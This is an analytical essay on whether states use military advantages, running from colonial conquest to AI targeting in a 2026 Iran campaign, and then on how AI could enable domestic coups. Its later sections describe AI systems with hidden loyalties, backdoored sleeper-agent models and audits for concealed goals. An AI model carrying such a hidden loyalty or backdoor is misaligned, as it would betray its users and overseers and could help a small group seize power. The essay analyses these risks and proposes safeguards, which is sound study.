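A study of how often states use a military advantage should choose cases by who had one, and only then look at what they did with it. This is hard to do thoroughly because the usual indices of national power count things like soldiers, steel and population, so they miss a lead in a single weapon. A neighbour may also give in as soon as it sees the weapons, and the absence of war can then look like restraint. A handful of well-known cases therefore can't show how often governments use a lead. Comparing what one government did to different rivals at about the same time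 is more informative, because its rulers and institutions were the same.

### Machine guns and colonial conquest

On 2 September 1898, outside Omdurman in Sudan, General Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against 35,000 to 50,000 men of the Mahdist State, an Islamic government that controlled most of the country. Kitchener had about forty Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns, as well as artillery, modern rifles and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight. About 12,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

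Thirteen years earlier, a British column of 1,400 had fought the same enemy at Abu Klea. Its hand-cranked machine gun jammed, and the Mahdists broke into the British formation. The British still won, with 74 dead to the Mahdists' 1,100, a ratio of only about 15 to 1. By 1898 the guns were more reliable, and Kitchener had built a railway across the desert that could supply a much larger army.

The British government did not always use its advantage over the Mahdists. William Gladstone's government withdrew from most of Sudan in 1885 and Britain left the Mahdists in control for the next eleven years, since reconquest looked expensive and other quarrels seemed more urgent. Lord Salisbury's government ordered the advance in March 1896, days after Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army at Adwa, and while British ministers feared that France would reach the upper Nile first. The campaign cost about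 £2.4 million, half of it for railways. The main changes since 1885 were the fear of France and the cost of reconquest, as Britain had an elected government throughout and the Mahdists could never have attacked London.

Seventeen days after Omdurman, Kitchener reached Fashoda, further up the Nile, where a few French officers and about 120 African soldiers had raised the French flag. He could have destroyed them within minutes, but France had a large army and a navy, so he left them alone while the two governments argued. Britain prepared its fleet for war, and France, whose navy was weaker, ordered its men to leave. Britain got what it wanted at both Omdurman and Fashoda, but at Fashoda, where the other side could have hurt it, it did so without fighting.

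Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that other historians had spent too much time on why Europeans wanted empires and too little on what made them easier to conquer. Steamboats took soldiers up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and breech-loading rifles let a few hundred of them defeat thousands. When a British expedition went up the Niger in 1841, about a third of the Europeans died. In 1854 the Europeans on another expedition took quinine daily and all survived. By the figures Headrick quotes, Europeans and their descendants occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. If he is right, governments can conquer more simply because conquest has become easier, even if they are no more aggressive than before.

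Headrick's later book, *Power over Peoples* (2010), gives more attention to failures. Disease destroyed a Portuguese army that marched up the Zambezi in the 1570s. In southern Chile the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent of Spain for more than two centuries. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought European rifles and artillery before he beat the Italians. The United States lost the Vietnam War even though its aircraft dominated the sky over South Vietnam. In these cases the terrain made the better weapons less useful, or the other side found a way to counter them.

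Parliamentary governments carried out much of the colonial conquest, and the people they conquered could not vote in their elections. Most British men could vote by 1898, and France was a republic when it took Madagascar and much of West Africa. Elected politicians sometimes objected. French deputies brought down Jules Ferry's government in 1885 after a military retreat in Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, but France kept Tonkin. Gladstone's critics wanted more force, and he nearly lost a vote of censure that year for failing to rescue General Charles Gordon from the Mahdists. After Omdurman, some members of Parliament condemned the killing of wounded Mahdists, but Parliament awarded Kitchener £30,000.

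The type of government may have made more difference to how conquerors behaved after the conquest. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but from 1885 he ruled the Congo as his own property and answered to no parliament there. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to make villagers collect rubber. After an international campaign, Belgium's parliament took over the territory in 1908. The worst of the forced rubber collection then ended, although Belgium ruled the Congo until 1960.

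### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It dropped the first two bombs it had ready on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Japan had no atomic bomb and could no longer seriously threaten American cities. A conventional fire raid on Tokyo that March had already killed about 100,000 people, so American leaders had accepted killing on this scale before they had the bomb. On 10 August President Harry Truman forbade dropping a third bomb without his express permission, and Japan announced its surrender five days later.

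The United States did not use atomic bombs again in the four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its stockpile was much smaller than most people assumed at the time.

| Date | American atomic bombs |
| --- | --- |
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | about 170 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the Air Force did not keep these early bombs assembled. A crew of 39 needed more than two days to put one together, and until the end of 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

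Some Americans did want the United States to use its atomic monopoly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of such weapons. The debate intensified once the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war because an attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, would leave its army able to overrun much of Europe and Asia, and would be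 repugnant to many Americans. That September, Truman publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint until about 1948, but a weaker one after that. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not think the bombing alone would bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few good ways to deliver them to America. President Dwight Eisenhower also considered preventive war but rejected it.

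The Soviet army in Europe explains more of America's restraint. The United States had cut its armed forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so the Soviet Union could have responded to an atomic attack by occupying America's allies. To win, the United States would also have had to occupy the largest country in the world, which few Americans would have accepted so soon after World War II.

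Moral objections are harder to weigh. In July 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His scruples probably made him less willing to use it again, but they had not stopped him from approving its use in 1945, during a total war. Ignorance also mattered, because the theory of preventive war predicts an attack when leaders see a sudden shift in power coming. American leaders did not expect a Soviet bomb so soon. As late as July 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

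The Philippines is a better counterexample than the American nuclear monopoly to the claim that any government with a decisive advantage would use it without limit. The United States could have kept its colony by force but gave it independence in July 1946, as Congress had promised in 1934, though it kept military bases and trade privileges there. The monopoly, which people often cite as proof that a democracy with overwhelming power will hold back, is a poor counterexample because the United States could have lost its allies in western Europe by attacking the Soviet Union.

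The American nuclear monopoly also did not make the Soviet Union obedient. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945, but he got no important concessions. In 1948 communists backed by Moscow seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade. No autocracy has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so Truman's choices cannot be compared with those of an autocrat in the same position.

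### Whether nuclear threats work

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which stops another state from doing something, from compellence, which forces it to do something, such as hand over territory. A government that wants to use an advantage for gain needs compellence. CNAS (2014) notes that two of the most widely discussed statistical studies on the subject appeared in the same journal issue in January 2013. They seem to contradict each other.

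Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear states' compellent threats, which demand a change to the status quo, were no more likely to succeed than other states' threats. They argue that a threat works best when the state making it could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and a government that used them for gain would face serious consequences.

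Matthew Kroenig found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. In his theory, each side tries to outlast the other while the risk of nuclear war rises, and the side that would suffer less in such a war can tolerate more risk. Suppose winning is worth 10 units to each state, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to the stronger state and 200 to the weaker one. The stronger state would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent to win, and the weaker one only 5 per cent. If the war would instead do 1,000 and 1,100 units of harm, those limits would fall to 1 per cent and about 0.9 per cent, so superiority would hardly matter.

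| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | More than 200 threats, 1918–2001 | 20 crises, 1945–2001 |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | Nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | The target gives in to a demand | The state achieves its basic goals |

Both findings could be correct. If a nuclear state tells another to leave an island and the other stays, that is a failed threat in the first study, but it can be a win for the state that stayed in the second. Todd Sechser built his own dataset partly because the standard ones mix compellent threats with deterrent ones, as he explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. Kroenig used one of those standard datasets, so his result may show that larger arsenals help states keep what they have.

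Kroenig's finding is also less certain than it looks. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later version of his analysis, found that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals, according to its abstract. But his 52 observations come from just 20 crises, because he counts each pair of opponents once from each side. Higgins reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model.

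Kroenig objects that even conventional strength doesn't seem to help states succeed in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, which he finds implausible. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that strong states ask for more, so they won't necessarily succeed more often. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both studies have a related problem, because states that expect to lose often back out before a crisis reaches the stage that researchers record.

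Success rates for open threats can hide an advantage because they leave out disputes that states win without making a threat. Suppose that nuclear and non-nuclear states each have 100 disputes. Nuclear states win 60 without a threat, make open threats in the other 40, and succeed in half of those. Non-nuclear states win 20 without a threat, make open threats in the other 80, and also succeed in half. Both groups would have a 50 per cent success rate in data on open threats, but nuclear states would have won 80 disputes and non-nuclear states 60.

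Open nuclear threats are too rare to resolve this. Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book had only 19 to work with, according to a reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. The case histories are disputed too. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines the documents on four crises that advocates of superiority cite, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and rejects the advocates' interpretation. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1962, but President John F. Kennedy still secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Nuclear weapons have clearly not let their owners take what they like, though a larger arsenal may still give a small advantage. We can't tell from the crises in Kroenig's data what would happen if one side could disarm the other completely.

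### Drone strikes outside declared wars

The United States has carried out drone strikes in countries where its forces were not openly fighting a war, unlike in Iraq and Afghanistan. The first killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda in Yemen in November 2002. Strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, and strikes in Somalia came later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, counted 57 strikes in the three countries under President George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones.

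In 2016 the Obama administration reported that its 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau's estimate for the same years was 380 to 801, so its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest. Officials said they had secret information about who the dead were, but outsiders could not check it.

Elected presidents thus carried out hundreds of strikes with a weapon that put no American pilots at risk, as Sauer and Schörnig's theory would predict. The militants had nothing comparable, though a suicide bomber killed seven CIA employees and contractors in December 2009 at a base in Afghanistan that supported the strikes. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but its leaders privately permitted many of the attacks they condemned in public, so the strikes there were not really attacks on a nuclear power. Obama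 adopted stricter rules in 2013, and strikes in Pakistan fell from more than a hundred in 2010 to a handful a year by the time he left office. The United States never tried to rule Yemen or Pakistan, and could not have done so with drones.

### Maven and the 2026 campaign against Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Google helped build software that searched the footage, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project has since grown into the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can choose a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack, all on one screen. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in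 the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as the targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. RTÉ reports that Maven was credited with providing targeting information for American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. Late that year Palantir added Claude, which could sort possible targets by type and rank them.

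The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) gives a think tank's estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which is consistent with that count. Nobody outside the government seems to have checked the total, and it doesn't measure how much the strikes damaged Iran's forces.

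It is also unclear how much Maven contributed to the campaign, although its use there is well established. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain the calculation. Aircraft, missiles and years of earlier intelligence work also determine how many targets a force can hit. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a briefing in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. The most specific claim, that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, comes from unnamed sources. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* takes it from the Washington Post.

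### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Iranian figures range from 168 to at least 175. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials who took part in it described the findings to reporters.

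The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 the outdated entry went into Maven with other possible targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

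People had fewer chances to catch the mistake than in earlier wars. Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some officers at Central Command expected the software to flag out-of-date information, but investigators don't know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and one might not have caught the error.

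In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry later blamed overreliance on AI, among other things. Both accounts can be true, because the false entry was a human failure that could have led to the same strike without AI, but Maven helped planners produce targets faster than people could check them. Researchers call the habit of trusting a machine's suggestions automation bias, and in September witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not keep people in control of such systems (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

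A United Nations fact-finding mission was much harsher. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which made the attack a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, which the officials' published accounts did not mention. The White House dismissed the report, and Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold their own report until after the congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of both chambers of Congress were trying to force its release. American institutions have revealed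 much of what happened, but only after the strike.

Iran was still able to fight back. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that called Iran's opening attacks on American bases the most intense sustained air assault on American forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of it. American planners had chosen first-day targets hoping to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The United States was willing to attack Iran despite the risk to American soldiers in the region, but it was not willing to attack a country that could destroy American cities.

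### Regime type and retaliation

Two autocracies used their advantage differently. Fascist Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas and conquered it, after an earlier Italian invasion had failed. China under Mao Zedong defeated India's army in the Himalayas in 1962, then declared a ceasefire and withdrew from most of the land it had taken. Its supply lines were long, winter was coming, and the United States had begun sending India weapons.

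| Government with the lead | Rival | What the rival could do in return | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1898 (elected) | Mahdist State | Very little | Conquered it |
| Britain, 1898 (elected) | France | Fight a major war, with a weaker navy | Threatened war and got its way |
| United States, 1945 (elected) | Japan | Very little against American cities | Used two atomic bombs |
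| United States, 1945–49 (elected) | Soviet Union | Overrun western Europe | Did not attack |
| Italy, 1935–36 (autocracy) | Ethiopia | Very little | Conquered it |
| China, 1962 (autocracy) | India | Fight on, with American help | Won, then mostly withdrew |
| United States, 2026 (elected) | Iran | Kill soldiers at nearby bases | Bombed thousands of targets |

In these cases, the rival's ability to retaliate predicts the use of force better than regime type does. Both elected governments and Italy's dictator attacked when they expected losses they could bear. Britain and the United States had many of the largest leads because they were rich and industrially advanced, so the large number of elected governments in the table doesn't mean that democracies are more aggressive. Rivals that can retaliate are usually also hard to conquer, so the cases don't prove that the threat of retaliation was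 what prevented attacks.

However, strong states did not always conquer weaker ones. Britain left the Mahdists alone for eleven years, and the United States gave up the Philippines. Governments also need a reason to attack, and they may get what they want more easily by agreement or by trade, as the United States did when it bought Canada's uranium.

Regime type seems to matter more for whether governments try to keep territory. Since 1945, autocracies have made some of the most blatant attempts to annex a neighbour's land, such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 and Russia's annexations in Ukraine. Democracies have done it too, as when India took Goa from Portugal in 1961. But the United States, which has had the largest military lead of any country since 1945, has mostly used it to bomb other countries and to threaten or replace their governments, and has seldom taken their territory.

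## How AI could let rulers use force at home

Fear of retaliation restrained several governments that had a large lead over a foreign rival, but citizens seldom have an army to retaliate with. Their protection has often been that a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If machines could do this work, a ruler might be able to use much more force than past rulers could. This is the main reason to think that judging by history would lead us to underestimate how far a government with advanced AI might go.

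### Why rulers have needed other people

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads the country, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition includes millions of voters, and a leader can reward that many people most cheaply with things they all share, such as clean water. A dictator's coalition may be a few hundred generals, security chiefs and businessmen, whom he can pay directly.

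In a simplified version of the model, a dictator has $1 billion a year to spend, a selectorate of 10,000 and a coalition of 500. A supporter who helps a challenger take over has a 5 per cent chance (500 ÷ 10,000) of a place in the new coalition, where an equal share would be worth $2 million. Switching sides is therefore worth $100,000 on average. To keep his supporters loyal, the dictator has to pay each of them slightly more than that, or about $50 million in total. He can spend the other $950 million as he likes.

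If machines let him manage with 50 supporters, they would cost him about $5 million in total, and he would have less reason to spend money on anyone outside the coalition. But this assumes the selectorate stays the same size. If machines also cut it to 1,000, each remaining supporter would have a better chance of a place in a challenger's coalition and would cost about $1 million, bringing the total back to $50 million. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks objects more broadly that powerful supporters often hold positions that would survive the ruler's fall, so they depend on him less than the theory assumes.

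Soldiers are the most dangerous supporters for a ruler to depend on. Svolik (2012) argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and secret services can handle everyday repression but don't have the numbers to stop an uprising of tens of thousands of people. Only the army can, and the weapons and privileges that let it crush the opposition also let it overthrow the ruler. He quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

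Svolik describes how a ruler's relationship with the army depends on how much the ruler needs it. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, badly equipped and out of politics. It never threatened them, but when protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help and President Ben Ali fled. In Cuba in the 1930s, governments needed the army so badly that they gave in to it. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to remove him. Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

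When the threat of mass unrest is moderate, generals threaten to intervene and governments test whether they mean it, which sometimes ends in a coup that neither side wanted. Svolik found in *Contracting on Violence* (2013) that military intervention was most likely under these conditions. Soldiers had a direct or indirect part in about 30 per cent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008, according to Svolik's *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012).

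Armed machines would appeal to a ruler in this position because he could use them to put down an uprising without sharing power in return. Rulers have looked for substitutes for their own soldiers before. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy survived with the help of 1,200 Saudi troops, who had no place in Bahraini politics. But whoever maintains and updates the machines could make the demands that generals make now. Secret police already have this kind of leverage. The model in *Preventive Repression* (2018) includes security agents who use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

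### What happened when soldiers refused

The most cited evidence on refusal is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to change a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The study also records whether the security forces defected, meaning that they failed to carry out orders on a large scale.

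Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. In Stephan and Chenoweth's statistical model for nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success relative to failure by 46.5. If a campaign's odds of success were 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent chance, leaving partial successes aside), defections would raise them to about 12 to 1 (92 per cent). The campaign would be between four and five times as likely to succeed, so the common claim that defections make success "46 times more likely" is wrong. Among violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

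Even the corrected figure probably exaggerates the effect of refusal. Soldiers are more likely to desert a government they think is about to fall, so some defections are a result of a campaign's success. The data also leave out campaigns that governments crushed before they grew large enough for historians to notice. The whole body of work is also now in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the article. They concluded that it misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the models. The book's website has carried an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026. An August working paper by Chenoweth and Stephan, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, calls the evidence "surprisingly strong".

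That dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. The more important question here is whether governments can survive when their forces stop obeying. The historical cases on that question are easier to interpret than the regressions.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some militiamen had stayed away. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, telephoned Berlin for instructions. When he didn't get an answer in time, he and the police commanders decided not to stop the march. Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

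In Beijing that May, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city to enforce martial law. China's leaders replaced him, later imprisoned him, and brought in units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square and killed at least several hundred people. Xu's refusal was braver and more explicit than anything the commanders in Leipzig did, but it failed because his superiors were determined to use force and had other units to send. The Leipzig commanders were able to prevent a crackdown by hesitating because nobody in Berlin would take responsibility for ordering one.

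Security forces that fail a government during peaceful protests typically seem to do so by quietly holding back. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. Shirking is much less risky than mutiny because a soldier can claim that he got lost or didn't hear the order. A ruler with reliable armed machines would lose little to this kind of disobedience.

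### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The paper describes three routes.

In the first, a head of government or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Soldiers in most democracies swear loyalty to a constitution or a country and have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. An AI system that simply follows its chain of command has no such duty unless its designers give it one.

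The second route is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build an AI system could make it secretly serve them while it appears to serve its users. If the armed forces then relied on it, the system might use their own equipment against them. The danger would grow if AI systems designed their successors, because a hidden loyalty could pass to later generations.

The third is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. They could use it to gain power gradually, without commanding any troops at the start.

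Nobody has staged a coup in any of these ways, so the case for all three rests on theory and analogy with ordinary coups, though there is also some laboratory evidence for hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a developer can hide a simple instruction in a model, but a model would have to do much more than follow one to help someone take over a country.

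### Elected leaders and company executives

An elected leader is better placed than most people to take the first route, because he already commands the armed forces legally. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. The 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, had the army's support when he closed Congress in 1992, and he stayed in power until 2000.

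Yoon failed partly because the soldiers were reluctant, and partly because the legislature was determined and large crowds had gathered outside it. But if the units at the Assembly had been machines that did whatever the president ordered, lawmakers might never have held the vote.

A company executive has no legal authority over soldiers or police, so he would have to rely on hidden loyalties in systems the company sold to the state, or on exclusive access to its best models. Either method would require far more capable AI than a president would need, because a president already commands an army and can present his orders as lawful. An executive's one advantage is that he may know what a new model can do months before any official does.

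### Ten commanders

Replacing people with machines that always obey could make a ruler's plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose that the plan needs ten commanders to obey, and that each does so with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If machines replace eight of them, the ruler needs only two people to obey, and the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent.

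Real commanders take account of what others will do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they think the others will join, because being on the losing side can mean prison or death. Suppose the first of ten commanders obeys with probability 0.8 and the other nine watch him. If he obeys, each of them obeys with probability 0.95, and if he refuses, with probability 0.2. Each still obeys 80 per cent of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The chance that all ten obey is now 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50 per cent.

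A ruler may also have more units than he needs, as China's leaders did in 1989. The table also includes the case where any seven of the ten units are enough.

| Chance that the plan succeeds | Ten commanders | Two commanders and eight machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten needed, each decides alone | 11% | 64% |
| All ten needed, the others watch the first | 50% | 76% |
| Seven needed, each decides alone | 88% | 100% |
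| Seven needed, the others watch the first | 80% | 100% |

When commanders can see whether the others obey, a ruler who needs all of them is much more likely to succeed, because each commander's obedience encourages the rest. A ruler with more units than he needs is slightly less likely to succeed, because he could survive a few isolated refusals, but a single visible one is likely to spread. This gives him a reason to keep his officers from communicating, as coup-proofed armies do.

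Machines therefore add less to the power of a dictator who has plenty of loyal units than the first row suggests. They could add much more to the power of a leader whose officers would mostly refuse. If each commander decided alone and obeyed an illegal order with probability 0.3, the chance that at least seven of the ten would obey is about 1 per cent. If obedient machines replaced eight of them, the chance would be 100 per cent, whatever the two remaining people did. On these assumptions, machines would remove the most protection from countries whose officers obey the law.

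The machines in the example never fail. If each of the eight had a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the 64 per cent in the first row would fall to about 42 per cent. If all eight ran the same software and so worked or failed together, the figure would be 61 per cent.

### The people machines still need

An autocrat who replaces a commander with a machine still needs technicians to repair drones, companies to supply parts and software, and somebody to choose the targets. If he imports his machines, he also depends on the exporter, which could cut off spare parts or updates.

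The technicians who maintain the machines can refuse too, but their refusal usually takes effect more slowly than that of soldiers who won't fire, which makes an operation fail the same night. Machines that are already fuelled and armed may keep going for days or weeks without maintenance, and a coup can be over by then. Technicians are therefore a better safeguard against prolonged rule by force than against the initial seizure of power.

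After seizing power, though, a new government still needs civilians to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops took over Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. The regular army would not fire on them, but civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders and workers held a general strike. The putsch collapsed within days. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth similarly said that a successful campaign has to win over other elites as well as the security forces. In the 2008 article's figures, nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection by the security forces. In many of the 1989 revolutions, officials and other civilians may have been the ones who changed sides.

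AI could also weaken this protection if it took over enough of the work of civil servants and power-station engineers. That would require much broader automation than creating a few loyal combat units. Even those units are a long way off at the rate armed forces have been adopting autonomous drones. No army in 2026 could hold a capital city with machines alone, and anyone who tried would need thousands of human soldiers, most of whom could still refuse.

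### Proposed safeguards and replies to them

Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI companies have their systems audited for secret loyalties, share their most capable models with several institutions, and write and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading datacentres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

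Using several suppliers works much like adding commanders. Suppose each supplier's systems have a 50 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order. If one company built all eight machines in the example, all eight would obey half the time. If four companies built two each, and their systems' responses were independent, all eight would obey only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The benefit would shrink if the companies trained their systems in similar ways, or if the ruler needed only some of the machines.

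In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that designers should give AI agents something similar to a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders, so that they won't break important laws even for a government official. This would be hard to apply because leaders who seize power usually claim to be acting legally. Yoon and Fujimori, for example, both announced their measures as responses to an emergency. An AI system might have only minutes to decide whether a decree was valid, a question that could take judges months. A developer could set it to do nothing in doubtful cases, but commanders would then worry that it would fail to act in a real war.

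The Pentagon has been moving away from letting suppliers set such limits. Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials can reasonably object that nobody elected a company to decide what the armed forces may do. A supplier's veto could prevent a coup by a president, but it also gives the supplier some of the leverage that Svolik's generals have. If legislation set the limits and independent inspectors checked compliance, neither a president nor a company could remove the limits alone.

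Audits can sometimes find hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data, which suggests that governments should insist on more than a customer's access to the systems they buy. The results are encouraging, but a real plot could be harder to find, because these teams knew they were looking for something and the people who hid the goal had no plot to protect.

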